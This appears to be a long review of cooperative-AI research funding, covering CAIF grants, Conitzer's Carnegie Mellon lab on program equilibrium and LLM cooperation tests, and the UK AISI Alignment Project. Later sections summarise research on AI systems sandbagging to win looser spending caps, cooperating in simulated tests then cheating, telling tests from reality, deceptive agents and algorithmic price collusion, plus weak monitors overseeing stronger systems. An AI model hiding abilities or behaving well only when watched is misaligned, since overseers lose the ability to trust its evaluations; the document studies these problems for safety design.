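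In results Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues published in 2024, most models used up the resource, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. The models did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The models in that experiment are now well out of date. The first version of the paper was public by April 2024, so the grant probably extended this research rather than started it.

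The Foundation gave £166,370 to Jakob Foerster's lab at Oxford, mainly to hire Christian Schroeder de Witt. Foerster and Schroeder de Witt worked with colleagues on opponent shaping, which means acting to influence what another agent learns. The petrol stations from the first section show why this is risky. Each earns 10 a day if both set high prices and 5 if both set low ones. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. Suppose station A sets a low price whenever B did so the day before, and otherwise sets a high price 70% of the time. B then earns an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 a day if it always sets a high price, 5 if it always sets a low one, and 6.65 if it alternates. B therefore learns to keep its price high, while A earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 = 11.2, more than the 10 it would earn if both always set high prices.

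A has taught B to cooperate and is also exploiting it. The Oxford researchers' method learned this kind of extortion by itself in a game with the same structure. Research on cooperation can therefore also produce tools for coercion. Even if the two stations cooperated fairly on high prices, their customers would object. The Foundation seems aware of the problem. It has since funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala, to develop ways of measuring how well AI systems can coerce, and noted that some of the abilities used for coercion also make promises credible.

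### Contests, retreats and the impact report

The Foundation gave Dylan Hadfield-Menell $134,175 for a contest at NeurIPS 2023. Entrants trained agents for Melting Pot, a set of simulated games that tests whether agents can cooperate with strangers. The contest offered only $10,000 in prizes but drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. The grant came to about $1,150 per team. Several entries beat the organisers' baseline agents. The Concordia Contest a year later used language models and attracted 197 participants and 878 submissions. Contests like these are a cheap way to reach people who already know how to train agents, but an economic theorist would have had little to submit.

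*Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) explains that the Foundation's 2025 impact report, which covers work up to the end of 2024, concentrates on activities and the reasons for expecting them to matter because many of the projects had not finished. Apart from money and contest entries, the highlights are intentions and opinions. For example, 74% of those who attended the 2024 summer school said it had made them more interested in a career in cooperative AI.

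The Foundation also held a retreat for senior researchers in Santa Cruz in 2024. A majority of participants said that it had started new collaborations and clarified their research priorities. This result is the most relevant one for anyone trying to recruit established researchers. The Foundation could easily check it two years later by asking the same people which collaborations had produced a paper and whether the co-authors had already been working together. A few papers by people who had not met before the retreat would be stronger evidence than a unanimous survey.

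It was reasonable for the Foundation to report activities so early, but it had made its first grants in 2021, and some had finished by the end of 2024. For those grants, it could have reported how other researchers used the results as well as what the grantees produced.

### Who used the multi-agent report?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Foundation released in February 2025, is better evidence of influence. The report sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and argues that groups of agents can fail in ways that no single agent does. One is a destabilising feedback loop, as when trading programs react to each other's sales and drive a price down. Another is emergent agency, in which a group pursues something that none of its members was built to pursue.

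The report's most visible success is a funding call of up to $10 million that the Foundation announced in June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the report inspired the call along with two other papers, one from Google DeepMind and one from ARIA. Each of the three papers came from a partner in the call, so the list is weak evidence of which paper persuaded anybody. Several of the report's authors also worked at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), cites the company's own 2025 research and mentions only that others had made similar arguments.

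Even so, the partners adopted the report's main claim, that making each model safe by itself is not enough, and offered nearly three times the total value of the Foundation's published grants. That counts as uptake, even if some of the partners were already allies of the Foundation.

The Foundation also took part in the consultation on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where it argued that the code should cover risks from interactions between AI systems. The safety chapter of the final code, published in July 2025, lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers of the most advanced models should consider. Those are the report's three categories, so the Foundation may well have had some influence. But hundreds of organisations commented on the drafts, and researchers had worried about collusion between AI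 systems for years. Comparing the Foundation's submissions with the drafts would show whether the wording appeared before or after the Foundation asked for it. The practical effect also depends on whether developers start testing for these tendencies, and being included in a long list gives them only a weak reason to do so.

### The $10 million call

The $10 million call was open to academic and independent researchers worldwide. Applicants could request grants in two tiers, up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million, to be spent over one or two years. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, managed the applications, and Google's charitable arm supported the fund. Applications were open from 11 June to 8 August 2026, and the partners planned to announce awards in the autumn.

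The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) names four priorities:

- realistic environments for testing groups of agents, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of how networks of agents behave and fail
- the systems that agents will rely on for identity, reputation and commitment
- ways to monitor and control large populations of agents

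Economists could contribute to most of these. They know, for example, that a seller's good reputation means little if he can discard a bad one and start again under a new name, and an AI agent could do that in seconds. But the partners call this a technical research fund, and much of the work they want is building and stress-testing software. An economic theorist would find it hard to apply without a collaborator who builds such systems, and 58 days is a short time to find one.

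The length of the grants is another obstacle. If an economic theorist took a year to write a paper and then waited the usual two years for a leading journal to accept it, the acceptance would come a year after even a two-year grant ended. Unless the partners made a special effort to reach economists, the awards will probably go to much the same kinds of people as the Foundation's first 17 grants did.

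## Setting up a university lab: the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) used its first major grant to help start the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Vincent Conitzer directs the lab, which develops game theory for advanced AI agents and focuses on how they could cooperate. According to CAIF's *Announcements*, CAIF gave $500,000 and the Center on Emerging Risk Research was to provide another $3 million. The combined $3.5 million for one professor's lab is nearly as much as the total of all 17 grants CAIF had published by July 2025.

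### One director and, mostly, one donor

Conitzer already worked in both computer science and economics, the fields that other programmes try to connect. His CV shows that he joined Duke in 2006 as an assistant professor of both, became a full professor of both in 2011, and added philosophy in 2015. At Carnegie Mellon his main post is in computer science, with secondary appointments in machine learning, philosophy and the business school, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Vincent Conitzer*. He has chaired EC, and he and the economist Preston McAfee were the founding editors of a journal on economics and computation.

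The lab's students are more firmly based in computer science. CAIF told prospective doctoral students to apply to Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, so an economics student interested in the subject would have had to change fields. Caspar Oesterheld was the lab's assistant director while finishing his computer science doctorate there.

The Center on Emerging Risk Research later became Polaris Ventures and is now Macroscopic Ventures, which also backed CAIF's launch. Nearly all of the $3.5 million therefore came, directly or indirectly, from one donor. Relying on one donor saves a director from writing many applications, but it puts the lab's funding at risk if the donor loses interest.

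The lab continued after its first grant period ended in 2025. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Conitzer and his student Emanuel Tewolde thank CAIF, Macroscopic Ventures and a fund belonging to Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They don't give amounts, but Tallinn's money means the lab no longer relies on a single source.

Conitzer's list of papers gives a rough idea of whether the money produced research that would not have happened otherwise. ML Anthology's *Conitzer, Vincent*, which covers the main AI conferences but not EC, lists 18 of his papers from 2019 to 2022 and 22 from 2023 to spring 2026. Judging by titles, two of the earlier 18 papers concern cooperation between AI agents, or agents that are copied or forgetful, compared with about ten of the later 22. The lab seems to have redirected his research more than it increased his output, although his interests were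 already moving in that direction.

### How two nearly aligned agents end up at zero

In a talk also called *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) described two sellers on Amazon who let software set the price of a book about flies. One program set its price just below the rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the rival's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter, and the price reached $24 million before somebody intervened.

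Those programs were crude, and better ones would avoid the mistake. The lab's founding paper, *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), describes a failure that gets worse when the agents are smarter. Two AI agents each supply one part of a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its quality q is the lower of the two levels. People care only about q. Each agent also cares about q, but the agent with the lower level gets a bonus of 4, which the two split if they tie. Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma.

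If both agents choose 7, each earns 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 lowers q to 6 but takes the whole bonus, and earns 10. The same temptation exists at every level:

| Both agents choose | Each earns | An agent that drops one level earns | The other then earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
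| 0 | 2 | cannot drop | – |

The agents can reason through these steps in advance instead of going through them in practice. Level 6 is never worse than level 7, and it is better if the other agent chooses 6 or 7. A rational agent therefore rules out 7 and expects its partner to do the same. With 7 ruled out, 5 beats 6 for the same reason, and so on down to 0. If both choose 0, an agent that raised its quality alone would earn nothing instead of 2. Both agents choosing 0 is the only equilibrium, so people get the worst possible service even though the agents wanted nearly the same thing as the people did.

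Undercutting can occur even when the bonus is far smaller than 4 on the seven-point scale, and the agents are therefore more clearly close to perfect alignment, because only the ratio of the bonus to the size of a step matters. An agent that drops one step loses the value of that step and gains half the bonus, so it benefits from undercutting whenever the bonus is more than twice the step. If the agents can adjust quality in steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.03 is enough to lower both from 7 to 0.

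People don't always behave like this. In a 1999 experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues, players stayed near the top when the bonus was small. The argument therefore applies to agents that maximise their own payoff and expect others to do the same. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that standard learning algorithms, which pursue only the learner's own payoff, would also end up at zero.

### Programs that read each other's code

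Game theorists usually explain cooperation by repetition. People cooperate today because the other side could punish them tomorrow for cheating. This explanation fails when a decision is made only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with a last $10,000 to spend. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and cleaning the other town's streets at nothing. Each fund gets 40,000 units if both spend their money on climate work, but only 30,000 if both clean their own streets. Yet whatever the other does, each fund gains 10,000 units by switching from climate work to its own streets, so both choose their own streets.

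Now suppose an AI program manages each fund, and each program can read the other's code before it decides. In a program equilibrium, neither fund can do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative program, which dates back to the 1980s, funds climate work if the other program is an exact copy of itself and cleans streets otherwise. If both funds submit this program, both support climate work, and neither gains by changing its code. But if one programmer adds a blank line, the programs are no longer identical, and both funds go back to cleaning streets.

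*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a more robust program. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates regardless of what the other program does. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, since each would wait for the other. Oesterheld's programs avoid this because each has a 1% chance of cooperating straight away, without simulating the other. When two of them meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, until one program in the chain cooperates without simulating. The chain has 100 links on average and is certain to end eventually. Each earlier program then copies the one it simulated, so both funds support climate work every time.

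Neither fund gains by submitting something else. Suppose Fund 2 submits a program that supports climate work with probability p. Fund 1's program then does so with probability 0.01 + 0.99p, and Fund 2 gets

30,000 − 10,000p + 20,000(0.01 + 0.99p) = 30,200 + 9,800p.

This is largest, at 40,000, when p is 1. A program that never cooperates gets only 30,200, because it exploits Fund 1 1% of the time. The 1% could be any probability below one half. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program gets the effect of repetition in a game played only once.

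Another family of programs cooperates only after proving mathematically that the other program will. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that these programs can cooperate with his own, so two developers need not agree on a method. His program also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could exploit them at no risk. He discussed how to avoid this in *49* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP.

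With three players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. If each program simulates two others 99% of the time, every simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, which makes more than 900 at the tenth level. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list fixes in advance how deep the simulations go, and each program saves results to avoid computing them twice.

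Some outcomes require the shared list of random numbers. In their example, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces evenly, and it takes two lawyers to enforce the split if one pirate cheats. Without the shared list, the two honest pirates often fail to hire lawyers at the same time. A pirate who cheats three quarters of the time can then average at least 10.6 pieces instead of 10.

All this requires that each party sees the real code and that this code makes the decision. Running the other program must not take too much compute, and that program must be unable to tell a simulation from the real decision, or it could cooperate in the simulation and then cheat. Even then, cleaning the streets remains an equilibrium, because if one fund's program always does that, the other can do no better than follow. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on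 that kind of outcome even when the programs could read each other's code.

### Improving a game without predicting it

Transparency can create many equilibria, and the parties may want different ones. Suppose two firms' delivery robots meet on a narrow pavement. Each can push ahead or give way, and the firm whose robot pushes ahead alone does best. A firm that expects its rival to give way would refuse an agreement to toss a coin for the right of way, even though the agreement looks fair. A less confident firm might also refuse as a tactic, pretending to be confident.

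A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that leaves nobody worse off, no matter how the original game would have turned out. The parties don't have to predict the outcome or reveal what they expect. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea at a conference in 2021, so it predates most of the lab's work. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example that fits the robots. Firm B's robot has a third option, turning back, which is worth 8 to Firm A and nothing to B. B would never choose this on its own, since giving way is always better for B.

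The firms agree that their robots will only announce "push" or "give way". The firms then carry out whatever the agreement prescribes for that pair of announcements:

| Announcements (A, B) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, push | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Collide with probability 5/12, otherwise both give way |
| Push, give way | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B turns back and A pays B 3 |
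| Give way, push | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B turns back and A pays B 5 |
| Give way, give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B turns back and A pays B 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the strategic situation exactly. For instance, in the equilibrium where both robots choose at random, each pushes one time in six in both games. If the robots play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither firm loses and usually at least one gains.

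The agreement can soften the threat of a collision, but it has to leave some chance of one. If pushing carried no risk, both robots would always push, and the firms would be back to arguing about who gets the right of way.

The method depends on three assumptions: nobody chooses an option that is always worse than another, the commitments are binding, and parties play games of identical structure in the same way. The third, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally, is plausible for perfectly rational agents but less so for language models. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models they tested did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player cooperation problem, because it is common in training data. If so, a model might play a familiar game differently from an unfamiliar one with the same structure.

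Later work has made such agreements easier to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld report that allowing payments made these agreements much more common in randomly generated games. They also found that a promise to destroy value can help, because it lets the parties raise one side's payoff without changing the other's. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), which Oesterheld and Conitzer took to TARK, applies the idea to an outsider who chooses which game others play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use programs that renegotiate whenever their first choices would lead to a wasteful outcome.

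### An agent that may be a simulation

A program that someone else can run may also have no way to distinguish a real decision from a simulated one. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with a game about trust. Player 1 can give player 2 $10, which is tripled to $30. Player 2 can then send some of the money back but has no reason to, so player 1 gives nothing.

Suppose player 1 can first simulate player 2 and hands over the money only if the simulated player 2 sends back x dollars. Player 2 has $30 and believes it is the simulation with probability s. Sending x back earns the real player 2 a profit of 30 − x if the decision is made in the simulation, assuming the real one also pays, and costs x otherwise. Paying is worthwhile when s(30 − x) is greater than (1 − s)x, which simplifies to s > x/30. Player 2 will return $15 if it thinks it is more likely than not a simulation. Player 1 profits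 from any x above 10, so the trade can work only if s is above one third.

Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate why it is hard to choose s with the example of a car whose AI turns on only in emergencies and keeps no memory of them. Half of all drivers are good and cause one emergency, and the other half are bad and cause two. Some philosophers say that when the AI turns on, the probability that the driver is good is one half, because the AI was certain to turn on either way. Others say it is one third, because among 100 drivers, the good ones account for only 50 of the 150 activations.

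The disagreement can't be settled just by seeing which answer leads to better decisions. Agents that answer one third tend to decide well if they consider only what their choice causes, while agents that answer one half tend to decide well if they also treat their choice as evidence of what their other copies do. A designer therefore has to choose the answer and the decision rule together, because a mismatched pair can produce an agent that makes predictable mistakes.

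By the same kind of reasoning, an agent facing its own copy may conclude that both will do the same thing, and so cooperate. *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, which Oesterheld, Conitzer and three others presented at NeurIPS in 2023, extends this to agents that are similar but not identical.

Overseers could also exploit an agent's uncertainty. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator that puts copies of trading programs into a simulated market and issues real fines for harmful strategies. A program that can't tell the simulated market from the real one has reason to behave well in both. Of the lab's ideas, this is the most directly useful for AI safety, because developers already test models in artificial settings, but it is also the most fragile, because it fails as soon as the model can tell the difference. Conitzer addressed that problem with Vojtech Kovařík and three others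 in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

### What language models did

For years nobody could test much of this, because no AI system could read an unfamiliar program and decide how to respond. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they also scrambled every label in the code. Models did worse on programs that use random numbers, which is a problem for the lab because Oesterheld's program uses them.

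Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. They instructed some copies to be cooperative, some to be deceptive, and some only to score well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could sustain itself, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In a harder game about collecting coins, the agents that only tried to score well took over.

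The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they relied on the opponent's past behavior. Repeated play probably contributed more to the cooperation in this experiment than transparency did. A single game with high stakes would be a better test of program equilibrium.

*CoopEval*, which the lab ran with researchers in Toronto, tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on four games. One was a small Traveler's Dilemma with prices from $2 to $5. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. With no help, all the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always chose the selfish option. In the Traveler's Dilemma, this meant following the founding paper's argument down to the lowest price, $2, which many human players don't do.

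Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can in theory support full cooperation. In the table, 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | Mixed population | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, with long records of past behaviour | 0.23 | not measured |
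| Changing partners, with simple records | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The results are encouraging for designers of marketplaces for AI agents. With repeated play, a mediator or contracts, cooperation rose as users switched to the models that earned more, but it fell when there was no such arrangement. Reputation was disappointing because models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with a stranger. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and they may handle reputation better.

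However, contracts and mediators are standard tools of economics, and contracts assume that somebody can enforce the payments. Tewolde and colleagues left the study of agents that read each other's code, the most distinctive idea in the lab's agenda, to future research, so the lab's own large experiment supports only the older ideas.

### Too far from real systems?

The obvious objection is that deployed AI agents don't meet the lab's assumptions. A company will not show a competitor its model's weights, and the competitor could not easily read billions of numbers. Even with a copy, it would have no simple way to check that the same copy makes the real decisions. Running a large model many times to predict one choice would also be expensive. In his 2023 talk, Conitzer himself called the code-reading result "very theoretical and probably very brittle".

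Conitzer replies that researchers too often imagine AI agents as people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*, he argues that designers can make agents fundamentally unlike human ones, and so avoid familiar tragedies in new ways. Unlike a human mind, software can be copied, and a rival can run it in advance. Cooper and colleagues add that the "program" could be a short written instruction that a language model follows, or a contract that runs automatically on a shared network, rather than the whole model.

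The reply is convincing about copying. Many customers already use the same model, so when two firms' agents negotiate, they may well be near-copies of each other. The reply is less convincing about inspection, because a developer can inspect its own model but a trading partner usually can't. Short instructions are easier to share, but they reveal little about how an agent will act if the model can ignore them. A funder who agrees would put more money into work on copies and simulated tests, and less into theorems about perfectly transparent programs.

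The theory could also help pricing programs collude. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge this risk, and Tewolde and colleagues advise caution because of it.

So far, mostly academics have taken up the lab's work. The UK AI Security Institute included agents that read each other's code in its list of problems, though the subject is much older than the lab. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, at the University of Washington, tried an agent based on the lab's work on similarity. They are not part of the lab, but its funder, CAIF, helped pay for their research. No AI developer appears to have released an agent that decides whether to cooperate by running its partner's code.

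### Where the people went

Oesterheld is the most senior researcher to leave. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, he finished his doctorate and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He studies how well models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, and does much of this work with the AI company Anthropic. He has also mentored newcomers in several training programmes. He still publishes on safe Pareto improvements, but game theory no longer seems to be his main job.

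This is a clear success if the test is staying in the field. It is weaker evidence that the lab recruited anybody, because Oesterheld had published his best-known program before the lab existed. The lab probably gave him a doctorate, a well-known co-author and several years to develop ideas he already had. That may be worth paying for, but a planner should not count him as a game theorist whom the money drew into AI safety.

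It is too early to judge the students. Tewolde was still at Carnegie Mellon in 2026, with a doctoral fellowship in cooperative AI, and Ratip Emin Berker, who works on repeated games and forgetful agents, was still publishing with Conitzer. An American doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years, so a student who joined in autumn 2022 would finish in 2027 or 2028, well after the first grant period ended. A funder who wants to judge a lab by its graduates has to commit beyond the first grant period, or at least agree at the start to check in year eight where each student and postdoc works and on what.

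## Funding established economists: the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute wanted to attract people who had not yet worked on AI safety, and it had far more money to do so than the Carnegie Mellon lab, which grew around a professor who already worked on cooperation between AI agents. The Institute opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this and promised that its money would not influence the choice of projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

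### Six weeks to apply, four weeks of help

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly 7% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000 (roughly $600,000). The Cooperative AI Foundation's published grants averaged about $220,000, and grants in the 2015 round averaged about $176,000.

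According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, teams had from 30 July to 10 September to submit a first proposal. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full application with the help of a Research Sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the application.

This help is the most original part of the design. An economic theorist may write an elegant proposal that assumes an AI system works for wages, and a month with an alignment researcher should be long enough to learn why that assumption fails. But teams got this help only after the largest cut, from 800 teams to 101. Before that, newcomers had only a webinar, published guidance, and six weeks of summer to read up on an unfamiliar field.

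The Institute planned to pay monthly in arrears, once a team had reported on its milestones. This suits universities better than independent researchers, because universities can wait for the money. It is also awkward for theorists, who cannot promise to prove a theorem by a set date.

The five selection criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. None concerned whether the team would do the work without the grant. The AI Security Institute's earlier Challenge Fund did call for research that would not happen without the money, according to the Institute's *Grants* page. Every applicant will claim to meet this condition, but a reviewer could at least compare the proposal with the applicant's recent papers.

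### At least two awards to economists

Economists lead at least two of the 60 funded projects. One award went to Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, and was one of three that the Institute described in its announcement. Another went to Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern for "Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust" (TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026)). Even at the maximum of £1 million each, these two awards would make up only about 7% of the funding.

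A few more awards fund work on subjects economists would recognise, though the researchers work in engineering and statistics. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that Benjamin Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. He and Ramesh Johari are also part of a project, led by the statistician John Duchi, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

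Two of 60 awards is a small share, though none of the Cooperative AI Foundation's first 17 published grants went to an economics department. Writing problems for economists probably helped attract them. The AI Security Institute's agenda had cited a 2005 paper by Bergemann and Morris as a possible way to deal with AI systems whose abilities nobody anticipated, which was a clear invitation to both theorists. The institute lists seven expert advisers for the project, including computer scientists and a psychologist but no economist.

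### An AI that can hide its abilities

Bergemann and colleagues released *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* a little over six months after the awards. Co-author Andrew Koh works at both Columbia and Google DeepMind. The paper describes an AI agent by the actions it can take, what it wants, what it believes about the world, and what more it will learn before it acts. The designer can reward or forbid actions, but may be unsure about all four.

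Bergemann and colleagues argue that economic methods can apply to AI systems even if the systems don't want anything. An auctioneer, they point out, can raise money without understanding how bidders' brains work, as long as the bidders behave consistently. If a developer retrains every system it catches misbehaving, the systems that remain will tend to be those that misbehave where nobody looks, even if none of them planned to.

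Their central assumption is that a system can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A program that can translate Finnish can act as if it couldn't, but a program that can't translate Finnish has no way to produce a good translation. (Job applicants mostly lie in the other direction.)

The assumption that an AI system cannot fake an ability is reasonable only if the test is good. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies AI agents that fake abilities by passing performance tests without doing the work their owners wanted. The assumption that a system can conceal its abilities may be too pessimistic, because researchers are working on ways to bring them out.

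The first theorem is a revelation principle, which means a developer doesn't need to consider complicated procedures. Suppose the developer puts each system through a long approval process, and a capable system does best by acting weak and accepting a small budget. The developer could instead ask each system what it can do, and give the same small budget to one that admits it is capable. That system then gains nothing by acting weak. It could already have told any other lie under the old process, and chose not to. So a rule under which no system gains by lying can achieve whatever the old process achieved.

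Economists have used versions of this argument for decades. Bergemann and colleagues proved that it still works when each system can tell only some lies and then chooses its own action. The rule must therefore deter a system from lying, from ignoring its instructions, and from doing both.

The theorem can rule results out, though it doesn't make any AI system honest. If no rule that makes honesty and obedience worthwhile can produce a result, no cleverer procedure will either.

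### When believing a test is worse than ignoring it

The main result on sandbagging, given in the first section, is that tests work perfectly if more capable systems are less biased and are useless if more capable systems are more biased. The delegation example from the second section shows why, and how much this matters. In that example, an AI system spends part of a budget on a repair and wants to overspend by b. A developer who knows b caps the spending at 1 − b.

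Now suppose she has one of two systems, each with probability one half. The more capable one can carry out any repair, and the less capable one only those that cost up to 0.9 of the budget. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other a bias of 0.4.

If the more capable system is the less biased one, the developer caps its spending at 0.9 and the other system's at 0.6. Acting weak would lower the capable system's limit by a third, so it shows what it can do. The weaker system would also benefit from the higher limit but can't pass the harder test.

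If the more capable system is also the more biased one, she would like to cap it at 0.6 and the other at 0.9. But the more capable system can then pretend to be the less capable one to get the looser cap.

| Situation | Cap on less capable system | Cap on more capable system | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable is less biased, developer uses tests | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.042 |
| More capable is more biased, developer believes tests | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.055 |
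| More capable is more biased, developer ignores tests | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.047 |

In the bad case, a developer who trusts the tests loses more than one who never runs them. The developer's best option is to set the same cap on both systems, at 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. More generally, Bergemann and colleagues proved that a system will reveal its ability only if a better score never brings a tighter cap.

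Bias might also rise with ability and then fall, for example if very capable systems come to share human values. In that case the developer should treat some neighbouring levels of ability alike and loosen the cap for systems that prove extremely capable, so testing is useful for part of the range of ability.

The theorem relies on the strong assumption that bias depends only on ability, in a way the developer knows. Two companies' models could get the same score but have quite different biases because the companies trained them differently. Bergemann and colleagues' solution to the sandbagging example doesn't cover a developer who faces both kinds of uncertainty at once.

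### Is it better to have an aligned AI or a predictable one?

In another example, every system can carry out any action, so tests of ability provide no information. Asking a system about its bias doesn't help either, because it would name whichever bias gave it the most freedom. Bergemann and colleagues proved that a single cap is then at least as good as any menu of permissions, as long as no possible bias is too large.

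Suppose training produces a system whose bias averages b̄ and has standard deviation σ. Greater interpretability, in Bergemann and colleagues' sense of the word, means a smaller σ. The best cap is 1 − √(b̄² + σ²). If the bias is as likely to be above its average as below it by any given amount, the expected loss is

L = b̄² + σ² − (2/3)(b̄² + σ²)^(3/2) − (2/3)(b̄³ + 3b̄σ²).

Average bias and uncertainty are substitutes in setting the cap, since the same increase in b̄² or σ² tightens it equally. Their effect on the loss is different. A small increase in σ² raises the loss by

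1 − √(b̄² + σ²) − 2b̄

per unit, which is larger when b̄ is small. Uncertainty therefore does most harm when the system is well aligned on average. The developer gives such a system a lot of freedom, so an unpleasant surprise is expensive. She allows a badly biased system so little freedom that it matters less exactly how biased it is. This is why Bergemann and colleagues call alignment and interpretability complements in value: an improvement in one makes an improvement in the other worth more.

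When the average bias is high enough, the expression turns negative and uncertainty helps. The cap limits the damage if the system turns out worse than average, while the developer gets the full benefit if it turns out better.

This probably does not apply to interpretability in the usual sense. Lowering σ in the model means replacing a training method with a more predictable one, whereas a developer who inspects a finished system learns which bias that system has and can set its cap to match. The table compares the two approaches for a bias that is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below its average.

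| Average bias | Reduction in loss if training always gave the average | Reduction in loss from learning the actual bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0068 | 0.0008 |
| 0.20 | 0.0039 | 0.0019 |
| 0.30 | 0.0009 | 0.0029 |
| 0.35 | −0.0006 | 0.0034 |

Predictable training is most valuable when alignment is good, as the theorem implies, but inspection is most valuable when alignment is poor. Inspection never does harm, because the developer can always ignore what she learns. Bergemann and colleagues include probes of a model's internals among the ways to improve interpretability. But people mostly use probes on models that already exist, so the theorem isn't a reason for funders to put off work on probes until alignment improves.

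The controls available to a developer should influence how she trains. Bergemann and colleagues consider a training method that lowers average bias but increases uncertainty. Without a cap, the developer would stop at an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. With a cap, she would accept a standard deviation of 0.20 to lower the average to 0.28, because the cap protects her from the worst cases.

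### One AI overseeing another

Bergemann and colleagues also study a weak monitor that oversees a stronger system. The monitor can observe the stronger system's bias but not the right action, and it may be biased itself. They design a set of reward schemes for the monitor to choose from, which doesn't require knowing the monitor's bias. Whatever the two biases, the monitor's best choice is the scheme that makes the stronger system do exactly what the human wants.

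In another case, several AI systems report on themselves, and the designer checks each report against the others. If different kinds of system hold different beliefs about their peers, she can bring about any outcome she likes. This assumes she can give unlimited rewards at no loss to herself, and Bergemann and colleagues present it only as a benchmark. Crémer and McLean's equivalent result for auctions, published in 1988, shows that a seller can sometimes extract everything the bidders would pay, though sellers don't manage this in practice.

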